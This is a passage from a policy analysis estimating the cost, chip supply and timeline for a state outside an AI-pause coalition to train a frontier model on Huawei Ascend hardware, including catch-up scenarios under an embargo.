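| Good use of 8-bit arithmetic | 5–8 | $20,000 | 2.5–4 |
| Poor logic yield (0.5 defects per cm²) | 8–10 | $21,100 | 4.2–5.3 |
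| Memory at five times the usual price | 8–10 | $25,800 | 5.2–6.4 |
| Productive 40% of the time | 14–17 | $20,000 | 7–9 |

SMIC's yield has little effect on the multiple because logic dies make up a small share of the chip's price. If the yield of Ascend 950 dies fell from 45 to 14 percent, the two dies in each chip would cost about $1,100 more. The price of memory has a larger effect. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI uses for smuggled HBM, 96 GB costs $1,440, but buyers on unofficial channels can pay several times the usual price. At five times Epoch AI's figure, each chip would cost about $5,800 more.

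Utilization has the largest effect. The estimate of eight to ten Ascends per GB300 assumes that the Ascend cluster is productive about 69 percent of the time. If failures cut that to 40 percent, the lab would need 14 to 17 Ascends per GB300. Better software could move the number almost as far in the other direction.

If the government covered half the price of each chip, the lab would pay 2 to 2.5 times as much, but the lab and the government together would still pay four to five times as much. The real cost to the country may be lower, because the price includes Huawei's profit. On the assumptions used here, the logic dies and memory in a 950DT cost only about $2,000 to $2,500. The remaining $17,500 or more covers packaging, testing, circuit boards, research and profit. If the government ordered Huawei to accept less profit, it would mainly be moving money from one Chinese organization to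 another.

Buildings and power supplies could raise the multiple, because an Ascend cluster draws several times as much electricity. If the full cost of both systems rose in proportion to their power, as in Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, the multiple would be about 7 to 8. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also compares whole data centers and finds that American ones are much more cost-efficient, even though Chinese electricity is often cheaper.

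The multiple is much lower for generating text, where memory bandwidth matters most. Epoch AI calculates that the 950DT and the B300 offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a GB300 generates text about three times as fast as a 950DT. The 950DT is half the price, so the multiple is about 1.5.

### Experiments and post-training

Before a lab commits months of computing time to a final run, it trains many smaller models, most of which it never releases, to choose the final model's design and mix of training text. Some of these experiments fail, and others have to be repeated at a larger scale to check that the result holds. After the main run, the lab trains the model to handle longer texts and then starts post-training.

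This is why Tech Buzz China and Cunningham warn that the final run may be a fifth or less of the total. For a K3-scale model, the whole program would then take about 245 days on 50,000 950DTs. They estimate that a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. Those chips would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and the whole cluster would cost about twice that.

At the same ratio, a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model would need 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in total. That would occupy 200,000 Ascend 950DTs for three and a half years. To finish within one year, a lab would need about 700,000.

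The size of the final training run can be a poor guide to the compute used by the whole program. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. But developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

A lab can spread experiments across different hardware more easily than it can the final run. A test on 1,000 chips can run anywhere that has 1,000 similar chips, and a failure stops only that test. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham count several suppliers besides Huawei. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025. Software platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore can already assign separate jobs to chips from different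 makers, so a lab could run its experiments on other chips and keep its Ascends for the main run.

The whole program may also have a lower cost multiple than the final run, because so much of post-training is text generation. Suppose a lab using Nvidia chips would spend half its budget on text generation and half on other training. If text generation cost about 1.5 times as much on Ascends and other training about 4.5 times as much, the whole program would cost three times as much.

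### When money cannot buy the chips

A large company could afford an $8 billion cluster. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though much of that went to serving customers.

*The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026) argues that a Chinese company could build a 100-megawatt training campus in Inner Mongolia within a year, but could not fill it with accelerators.

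DeepSeek's order for 160,000 950DTs shows that a buyer can have the money for chips and still have to wait for them. Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, relays Bloomberg's report that DeepSeek wants even more of Huawei's best chips, but that Huawei cannot make them. Filling the existing order could take more than a year. One of Bloomberg's sources expects shortages of memory and other parts to limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands this year. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers want more than it can make.

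While production is limited, a lab that pays more for chips only takes them from another customer. The extra money increases total supply only after CXMT and its suppliers have installed more machines, which takes years and depends partly on foreign equipment.

The shortage limits large runs much more than small ones. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs would use about a fifth of the 240,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese memory in 2026, while a cluster of 200,000 would use more than four-fifths. Completing 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would require about 1.1 million chips, almost five years of production at that rate. If Epoch AI's forecast for Chinese memory is right, Huawei could make chips with the same total computing power in about seven months in 2028.

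A government in a hurry could instead use an older chip, the Ascend 910C. It is faster than the 950DT in 16-bit arithmetic, so 200,000 of them in one place could complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 165 days with the same MFU and productive share. That is less than a quarter of the 907,000 910Cs that Cottier and Bye estimate Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, or about a third of the 610,000 that Epoch AI estimated it had made by the end of 2025.

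About 105,000 of these chips are already running at Horinger, according to Cottier and Bye, who estimated this from satellite images of the cooling equipment and from Huawei's chip sales. Those chips could complete the run in about 314 days, or a 10^26 FLOP run in 63 days. They are spread over three buildings, so Huawei would have to connect them with enough bandwidth, and it would also have to take them away from their current users. Under an embargo, the government could not replace chips made with TSMC dies and Korean memory when they failed.

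## How much extra cost a state would accept

An $8 billion Ascend cluster would cost about 0.04 percent of China's annual output, a tenth of the share that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program in their peak years. A government that badly wanted a frontier model could afford that, even at four to five times the price of leading-edge hardware. Losing the chips for other work, the danger of the model, and the coalition's response might matter more to it than the price.

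### When the program is worth its cost

A state has reason to go ahead if the expected value of the model exceeds everything it gives up:

p × (V − H) > M + S + r × R

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the program produces the model |
| V | The model's value to the state, compared with the best model it could use otherwise |
| H | The expected harm to the state from its own model, through accidents or loss of control |
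| M | The money spent on chips, buildings, staff and electricity |
| S | The value of other work the chips could have done, beyond their price |
| r | The chance that the coalition retaliates |
| R | The cost of that retaliation to the state |

Only V and H depend on whether the program succeeds. The state pays for the chips even if it fails, and the coalition may impose sanctions before anyone knows the result.

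Suppose that China buys 700,000 Ascend 950DTs, enough to develop a model with a final run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within a year. At $40,000 per chip for the complete system, M is $28 billion. Suppose also that scarcity adds another $28 billion, that the program has a 50 percent chance of success, and that there is a 20 percent chance of sanctions costing half a percent of China's output of roughly $20 trillion, or $100 billion. After subtracting H, the model would have to be worth at least:

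(28 + 28 + 0.2 × 100) ÷ 0.5 = $152 billion

This threshold would rise to $208 billion if the hardware cost twice as much, and to $304 billion if the chance of success fell by half. A government should therefore worry more about whether its engineers can keep the cluster running than about the price of the chips.

A state under embargo cannot buy leading-edge chips, so it has to choose between an expensive model and no model. For this reason, the inequality does not include the cost multiple. Leading-edge prices would cut M to about $6 billion, but the threshold would still be $108 billion if nothing else changed.

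### Past programs and present AI budgets

The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion and Apollo $98 billion in 2008 dollars, according to a comparison written for the US Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). Prices have risen by about half since 2008, so those totals are roughly $33 billion and $147 billion today. The technology vendor Lightsource reports a much higher Planetary Society estimate for Apollo, about $309 billion. That estimate starts from a larger total in 1960s dollars and adjusts more steeply for inflation.

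Measuring cost as a share of national output avoids having to choose a price index. Stine calculates that each program reached 0.4 percent of US output in its peak year. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) put the same share of today's US economy at about $122 billion a year. For China, it would be about $80 billion.

| Spending | Amount per year | Share of national output |
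|---|---|---|
| Five US technology companies, 2026 | up to $828 billion | 2.7% |
| Thirteen Chinese companies' AI infrastructure, 2026 | $139 billion | 0.7% |
| Manhattan or Apollo at its peak, scaled to China today | $80 billion | 0.4% |
| Ascend program for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model | $28 billion | 0.14% |
| Chinese state support for chips, average for 2014–2030 | about $9 billion | 0.05% |
| Ascend cluster for the final run only | $8 billion | 0.04% |

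The US figure, from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, covers all capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. The four companies other than SpaceX spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. At that rate, they spend $8 billion every three or four days. Rhodium Group forecasts in *Examining China's AI Financing* that the Chinese companies' total will reach $193 billion in 2027.

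The state's contribution is harder to measure. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate of well over $150 billion in Chinese government money for chips between 2014 and 2030. Spread evenly over 17 years, that is about $9 billion a year. The whole Ascend program would cost about three times that, but only a fifth of what Chinese companies are already spending on AI infrastructure.

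The program would soon become much more expensive if frontier models kept growing. If each year's model needed five times as much compute as the last, and chips did 30 percent more arithmetic per dollar each year, as Berg and Ho assume, the cost would rise from $28 billion in the first year to $108 billion in the second and $414 billion in the third. The second year's cost would be a larger share of China's output than the Manhattan Project was of US output at its peak, and the third year's would be about 2 percent of China's output.

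States have also accepted large overruns. The Manhattan Project was first estimated at about $148 million and ended up costing 15 times that. According to Stine, congressional leaders gave the War Department "essentially a 'blank check'" while knowing almost nothing about the work. But the Manhattan Project took place during a war, and both it and Apollo succeeded, so the two projects overstate what governments usually tolerate.

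In Stine's third case, US energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s, spending peaked at only 0.1 percent of output and then fell as oil became cheaper. The threat was mainly economic, the program had several conflicting goals, and private buyers had to want the results. For China, 0.1 percent would be about $20 billion a year, less than the Ascend program would need. A government might therefore balk at the cost if it saw a frontier model mainly as a commercial product, but it would be much less likely to balk if it saw the model as a weapon or a defense against one.

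### What Beijing and Chinese companies choose now

Huawei has paid SMIC 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC charges, and commentators quoted by Asia Times considered the 5nm phone chip project more political than commercial. This shows some tolerance for extra cost, but Huawei had already lost access to TSMC. The premium on a phone processor is also far smaller than the extra cost of a training cluster at four or five times the price.

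The Chinese government has made companies bear some of the cost of using domestic chips. It recently told data center operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Perry World House, and told fabs to buy half of their tools from domestic suppliers. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance is spending a larger share of its budget on domestic chips, partly to heed Beijing's call.

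Nvidia's H200 is a better test, because Beijing kept most of the chips out even though the United States had allowed their sale. In early November, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile has roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. With the MFU and productive time assumed for the Ascend cluster, 600,000 H200s could complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about six weeks.

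Beijing is evidently willing to give up a great deal of computing power to protect its own chip industry. This suggests that it does not yet consider a frontier model urgent, since otherwise it would probably have let American chips in. But it had other reasons to hesitate, including a fear that the chips could be a cybersecurity risk, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

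Beijing has also made exceptions for training. In July, officials told leading AI companies that they could apply to buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained why they needed the chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease the training bottleneck temporarily without abandoning self-sufficiency. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

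Companies mostly choose Nvidia when they can. Perry World House describes how ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on advanced American chips in other countries. Inside China, AsiaOne reports, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $112,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Two Ascend 950DTs have about the same rated 8-bit speed and would cost around $80,000 with their supporting equipment. If buyers paid the asking price, they paid about 40 percent more than for the two Ascends to get Nvidia's software and reliability, or to get chips soon.

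Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, more than the entire Ascend program in the example. The three companies started moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers only after new US restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Their earlier preference for Nvidia is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under an embargo.

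### Why a state can pay more than a company

A company has to recover its costs from customers or persuade investors to cover them. If a model would earn its developer $3 billion over the life of the cluster, the developer could justify spending $1.7 billion on Nvidia hardware but not $8 billion on Ascends. A government could still pay the $8 billion if it valued the model for military power, scientific research or independence from foreign suppliers.

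Chinese AI companies have little revenue to spare. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) cites Rhodium's finding that revenue from these companies' AI labs covers less than 8 percent of this year's infrastructure spending. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic report about ten times as much. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which back leading Chinese labs, are also spending more cash than they take in. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

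Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects finance to limit China's AI companies more than chip controls will in the long run. That is plausible for companies that have to expand every year in competition with American rivals. It is less plausible for a single government program, which could cost a fifth of what the industry already spends and would not need to make a profit.

American companies also face spending limits. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. Concern about AI spending then helped reduce the value of Nasdaq 100 companies by more than $1 trillion in one day. Investors can force a company to cut its spending long before that spending would strain a national budget.

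The Chinese government could pay for the program directly or order companies to contribute chips and staff. An order would keep much of the cost out of the state budget, but the companies would still lose money and computing power. If the order made them less willing to invest in later projects, economic growth would also slow.

### What the chips would otherwise do

The government can raise money faster than Huawei can make chips. In 2026, even the full $28 billion could not buy 700,000 Ascend 950DTs, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000, including those with smuggled memory. When supply is fixed, the price of a chip can be far below the value of what it does. If the right price for an Ascend were three times its list price, as the rise in H200 prices might suggest, the 700,000 chips would have a hidden cost of:

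700,000 × (3 − 1) × $20,000 = $28 billion

This is the value of S in the earlier example. It probably overstates the cost of a one-year program, because the chips would still have about three years of useful life afterward.

Serving users is the largest competing use of the chips. Estimates from Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that 200,000 Ascends could process 39 to 60 trillion tokens a day. If they spent 257 days training instead, China would lose 10 to 15 quadrillion tokens of service. At an illustrative 20 cents per million tokens, that would be worth $2 billion to $3 billion, more than the training run's $1.4 billion in equipment depreciation. Users might include scientists, programmers and factories, whose work could be worth much more than they pay for tokens.

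China currently eases this conflict by reserving scarce Nvidia chips for training and encouraging companies to run finished models on domestic ones. Under an embargo, the Nvidia chips would gradually wear out, and both kinds of work would have to share the Ascend chips.

Huawei's phone processors and Ascend chips both use SMIC's wafers. The logic dies for 200,000 Ascends would take 6,250 to 8,300 wafers, depending on packaging losses. A wafer holds about 450 phone processors of 140 square millimeters, and about three-quarters of them would work at the defect density in the earlier yield example. Making the Ascends would mean giving up two to three million working phone processors. That would hurt Huawei's phone business, but a government could probably accept the loss for one cluster.

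Military needs are harder to judge. According to Perry World House, the Chinese military wants AI to combine sensor data, support commanders' decisions, control drones and defend networks. Training and running language models for those tasks takes advanced chips. But many of the military's published requests involve small sums and short deadlines, and some uses, such as recognizing objects in images, can run on weaker hardware. Military work would probably tie up fewer chips than commercial services do. But in a crisis, commanders might refuse to wait nine months while a training run occupied the country's best cluster.

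### Whether a pause raises the prize

A pause could make an outside state willing to pay more. At present, a model that takes a year to develop on Ascend chips may be out of date when it is finished, and its developer has to spend more each year to keep up. If the coalition paused, the same model would hold its value for longer. A state that surpassed the coalition's best model could have the world's most capable model to itself, and the military and economic advantages could be worth far more than the $152 billion in the example.

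A state would get most of the benefit from surpassing the frozen frontier rather than matching it. Meituan already places LongCat-2.5 three to six months behind Anthropic's models on some tests, so catching up might bring only a modest improvement. Surpassing the frontier would require larger training runs and would mean developing AI that the coalition had judged too dangerous.

The pause would also make the state more responsible for that danger. In an open race, a state that holds back does little to reduce the risk, because its rivals may build the same dangerous model anyway. If everyone else has stopped, the risk depends mostly on that state's own decision. Finke expects the most important risks to fall on all of humanity, including the people of the country that develops the model. If China's leaders thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that cost ten years of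 national output, H would be:

0.001 × 10 × $20 trillion = $200 billion

That alone would exceed the example's threshold, although the hoped-for gains might be even larger. The strength of this reply depends on what the leaders believe. Finke points out that leading AI figures in both China and the United States have signed a statement comparing the risk with nuclear war. But a government that refused to join a pause might well have rejected their warning, or have suspected the coalition of exaggerating the danger to preserve its lead. Such a government would be the most likely to build the model, and fear of the model would restrain it less than it would other states.

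An outsider could face retaliation even if it did not share the coalition's fears. Finke expects members to press other states to join, and the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues allows sanctions and stronger measures. If sanctions were certain and cost China 2 percent of its output, or $400 billion, the threshold in the example would rise from $152 billion to $912 billion. No plausible increase in Ascend prices would have as large an effect. The coalition could probably also detect the project, since even 200,000 Ascends would draw about 360 megawatts, and a site that large is hard to hide from satellites.

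The threat has to be credible, however. Perry World House argues that the United States relaxed its technology policy after China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic components. China could restrict them again to make sanctions painful for the coalition. Finke notes that a reputation for keeping agreements is most valuable if trade between states with and without advanced AI remains profitable. A government that expected its model to make foreign trade much less important would fear losing trading partners less.

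The coalition could also respond by ending the pause. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, a recognized ground for leaving a treaty. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that a US national project could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, 400 times the size of the Ascend run considered here. If the coalition still had the chips and power for even a small part of that, the outsider might gain only a brief lead before facing the race that the pause had stopped.

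## Catching up while the frontier is frozen

An outside state that gave half of its new Ascend chips to one program could probably match a frozen frontier in one to five years. The time depends mainly on how many chips the state can make under the embargo and how quickly its researchers learn to train with less compute.

At present, the compute and knowledge needed to train a frontier model keep increasing while a lab collects chips. A pause would hold both constant, so chips acquired in the first year would still count toward the compute needed in the third.

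A limit on training compute would not be enough to freeze the frontier. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained below the limit, which is why the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues also restricts research.

### How quickly the chips add up

The estimates below come from a simple calculation, not a published forecast. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. With an MFU of 30 percent and 75 percent productive time, those chips would perform this much work in a year:

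120,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 0.75 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP

If the final training run gets one-fifth of the compute, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest, it would use about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of what Grok 4 took. One million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output in 2028, would perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A fifth of that is 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, almost three times what Grok 4 took.

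The state can also keep adding chips. If Huawei makes the same number every year, the total work grows with the square of time:

total work after t years = s × C × t² ÷ 2

Here C is the work that one year's chip production can do in a year, and s is the program's share of new chips. After two years, the program has done four times as much work as after one. The formula holds until chips start to wear out, which the estimates assume is after four years. From then on, new chips only replace old ones.

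The table shows how long the program would take, including experiments, if it got half of all new chips. The three targets are the compute used for Grok 4, the compute for a plausible 2026 model, and the higher figure from extending the growth trend.

| New chips per year, in H100-equivalents | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 (2026 output) | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 17 years |
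| 480,000 (memory production held at its expected end-2026 rate) | 1.7 years | 2.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 million (forecast for 2028) | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.8 years |

The bottom row is optimistic for a pause that starts now, since Huawei would not reach that rate until 2028 even without an embargo.

Keeping more chips for other uses delays the program less than proportionally. In the middle case, a 10^27 FLOP model would take 1.7 years with all the new chips, 2.4 years with half and 3.4 years with a quarter.

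The calculation omits two factors that would change its result in opposite directions. One is the difficulty of linking chips. The calculation assumes the program can use all its chips for the final run, which in the middle case would mean linking more than a million 950DTs. Nobody has shown that Ascends can work together on that scale. A cluster of 200,000 would need 514 days for the same run, which would delay the model by more than a year.

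The calculation also leaves out chips the state already owns. Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 490,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the program got half of those too, the time needed for 10^27 FLOP in the slowest case would fall from 4.9 years to about 2.3.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as researchers find better algorithms and training data. After reviewing the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that it falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a rate of two- to sixfold. MIRI, where Scher works, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

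These estimates differ so much partly because the data are thin. A common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through the results, which may include only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that its method could mistake this for fivefold progress every month, which compounds to 5^12, or 244 million times, per year. Comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b is more believable. The two used the same amount of compute, and gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on a general knowledge test. According to Ho, that implies two- to fivefold progress a year.

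Even the lower rates would change the outsider's schedule. These are the times for the 10^27 FLOP target, again with half of the new chips:

| New chips per year, in H100-equivalents | No progress | Twofold | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 4.9 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 480,000 | 2.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 1 million | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |

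An embargo that cut production from 480,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents a year would delay the outsider by two and a half years if algorithms did not improve, but by only four months if they improved tenfold a year. The 17-year case in the earlier table falls to 2.6 years if algorithms improve threefold a year.

### Whether progress would slow during a pause

Past rates of efficiency gains may be too high for an isolated state, because much of the measured progress came from making training runs larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design modern language models use, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to do equally well at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Labs could therefore gain efficiency each year just by using the same design at a larger scale. Today's frontier models already have that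 advantage, so it would not help an outsider match them with less compute. The evidence is limited because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23.

Finding new methods also takes chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why small tests can mislead. A method might halve the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP but cut it a thousandfold at 10^25, and a lab can find that out only by testing it at several scales. An outsider with few chips would probably miss some of the best ideas or take longer to confirm them.

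The coalition could slow the outsider further by keeping its research secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how much labs now learn from one another. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. During a pause, the outsider would lose access to the coalition's new discoveries but could still read papers already published. Chinese labs also develop their own methods, such as DeepSeek's techniques for saving memory and for reinforcement learning.

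For an outsider cut off from new foreign research, a twofold or threefold improvement each year therefore seems a safer assumption than tenfold.

### Learning from models that already exist

An outsider could save compute by training on the output of stronger models, a method loosely called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation doesn't take much text. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese lab MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

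The savings from distillation have limits. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Distillation also cannot take the outsider far beyond the models it learns from.

The coalition could block access to its commercial models, but it could not recall open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy. An outsider could continue training one of these instead of starting from scratch. China already has the strongest one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Blocking access to commercial models might also matter less than it seems, because Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that copying from American models contributed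 little to K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

AI systems could also do some of the research. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a chip embargo would do little to stop an outsider from using a trained model. AI agents spend much of their time generating text, which is where Ascend chips compare best with Nvidia's.

It is unclear how much this would speed up research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very demanding pieces of code on 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Even with millions of virtual researchers, progress could slow because some work is hard to divide. Ho also expects a shortage of training compute to hold back automated research. If those limits proved weak, the table's tenfold column would be the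 better guide.

### How far behind China starts

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a smaller gap in a more recent comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a common index on December 3, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public model now scores 368.

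Scores on public tests may understate how far some models are behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private tests, which developers cannot train for. The gap could also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

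DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to rely on Nvidia chips for their most important training, so neither the seven-month nor the three-month gap measures what China can do with domestic chips. Raschka also compares open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants. Meituan's LongCat models are a better guide to what domestic chips can do, though their chips may contain TSMC dies.

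Both gaps also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the frontier is frozen, the time still needed is what matters, and it can be much longer.

Suppose that the leaders have been using five times as much compute each year and getting ten times as much out of each operation. Their effective compute, which combines the two, then grows fiftyfold a year. A gap of three months is a factor of 2.7 in effective compute, and a gap of seven months is a factor of almost ten:

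50^(3/12) ≈ 2.7

50^(7/12) ≈ 9.8

If an outsider had no additional chips and improved its algorithms threefold a year, it would need 11 months to close the smaller gap and 25 months to close the larger one.

### Why it could still take many years

The embargo might work better than assumed in the tables. If Chinese HBM production collapsed from its low 2026 level, it would provide memory for only about two clusters of 50,000 950DTs. Those chips would perform 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP over four years, enough for a program with a final training run of about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Without better algorithms or older chips, the outsider would never match even Grok 4's compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and the program got every chip, the outsider could match Grok 4's capability in about a year and a half.

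The frozen frontier might also be higher than the best public models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached today's scores earlier with private models. If the coalition's best unreleased model were six months ahead of its public ones, the outsider would have to make up another factor of seven in effective compute, and it could not distill the unreleased model without access to it.

Much of what the leading labs know is not in their papers. Their engineers know which promising ideas failed at scale, how to mix training data, and what to do when a large run goes wrong. An outsider without that experience would have to repeat many of the experiments. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai already spend much more on experiments than on their final runs, even though they can read other labs' research. The outsider could try to hire researchers whose work the pause had stopped. Barnett warns that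 such moves could undermine limits on research, but notes that few people can advance the frontier, so their departure might be noticed.

Under most of these assumptions, catching up would take one to five years. It would take seven or more only if the embargo cut chip production sharply and algorithms improved very little, or if the frozen frontier were far above the largest training run with a published estimate.

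### What a pause would buy

A pause would keep some of its value after the outsider caught up, because the outsider would have fewer chips than the coalition had used before the pause and would probably advance more slowly from there.

Suppose that AI becomes unacceptably dangerous at 100 times the effective compute of the frozen frontier. At fiftyfold growth a year, an open race would reach that point in about 14 months. Suppose that the outsider, after catching up, improves its algorithms threefold a year and increases its computing power by half. Its effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and it would need another three years:

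ln 100 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 3.1 years

| Time to catch up | Outsider reaches the dangerous level after | Delay compared with a race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 years | 6.1 years | 4.9 years |
| 7 years | 10.1 years | 8.9 years |

The hundredfold threshold is arbitrary, since nobody knows where the danger begins. If it began just above the frozen frontier, the pause would delay it by little more than the catch-up time. Automated research could also shorten the time in every row.

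If catching up took one year, the coalition would have time to set up monitoring and negotiate with the outsider, but probably not to solve difficult safety problems. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. They estimate that even if the United States and China both paused, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years unless someone enforced the pause worldwide. A three-year catch-up time would therefore be similar to what they expect from that much broader agreement.

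In a seven-year pause, researchers could attempt longer projects, and most of the outsider's foreign chips would wear out. But the outsider would also have time to replace the tools it could no longer buy, so an embargo might weaken toward the end.

### If the outsider goes past the frozen level

Going beyond the frozen frontier would be harder than reaching it, because the outsider would have no stronger model to learn from and no proof that a particular approach worked. It would have to find new methods or train on a larger scale than anyone had before.

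The coalition could respond by resuming training. If it had kept its data centers and staff, it would not need the four months Finke allows for building a new data center. At the speed assumed earlier, Colossus 2 alone could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about a month and a half. The coalition might regain the lead quickly, but the race it had tried to stop would resume.

To prevent a dangerous model instead, the coalition would have to act before the outsider finished training. Barnett argues that once such a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy. If the outsider published the weights, as Chinese labs often do, companies and criminals inside the coalition could use the model too. Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse.

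Better algorithms would also make the outsider's project easier to hide. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a training run that takes 200,000 Ascend chips and 360 megawatts today would take about 7,400 chips and 13 megawatts in three years, and a site that small could pass for an ordinary data center.
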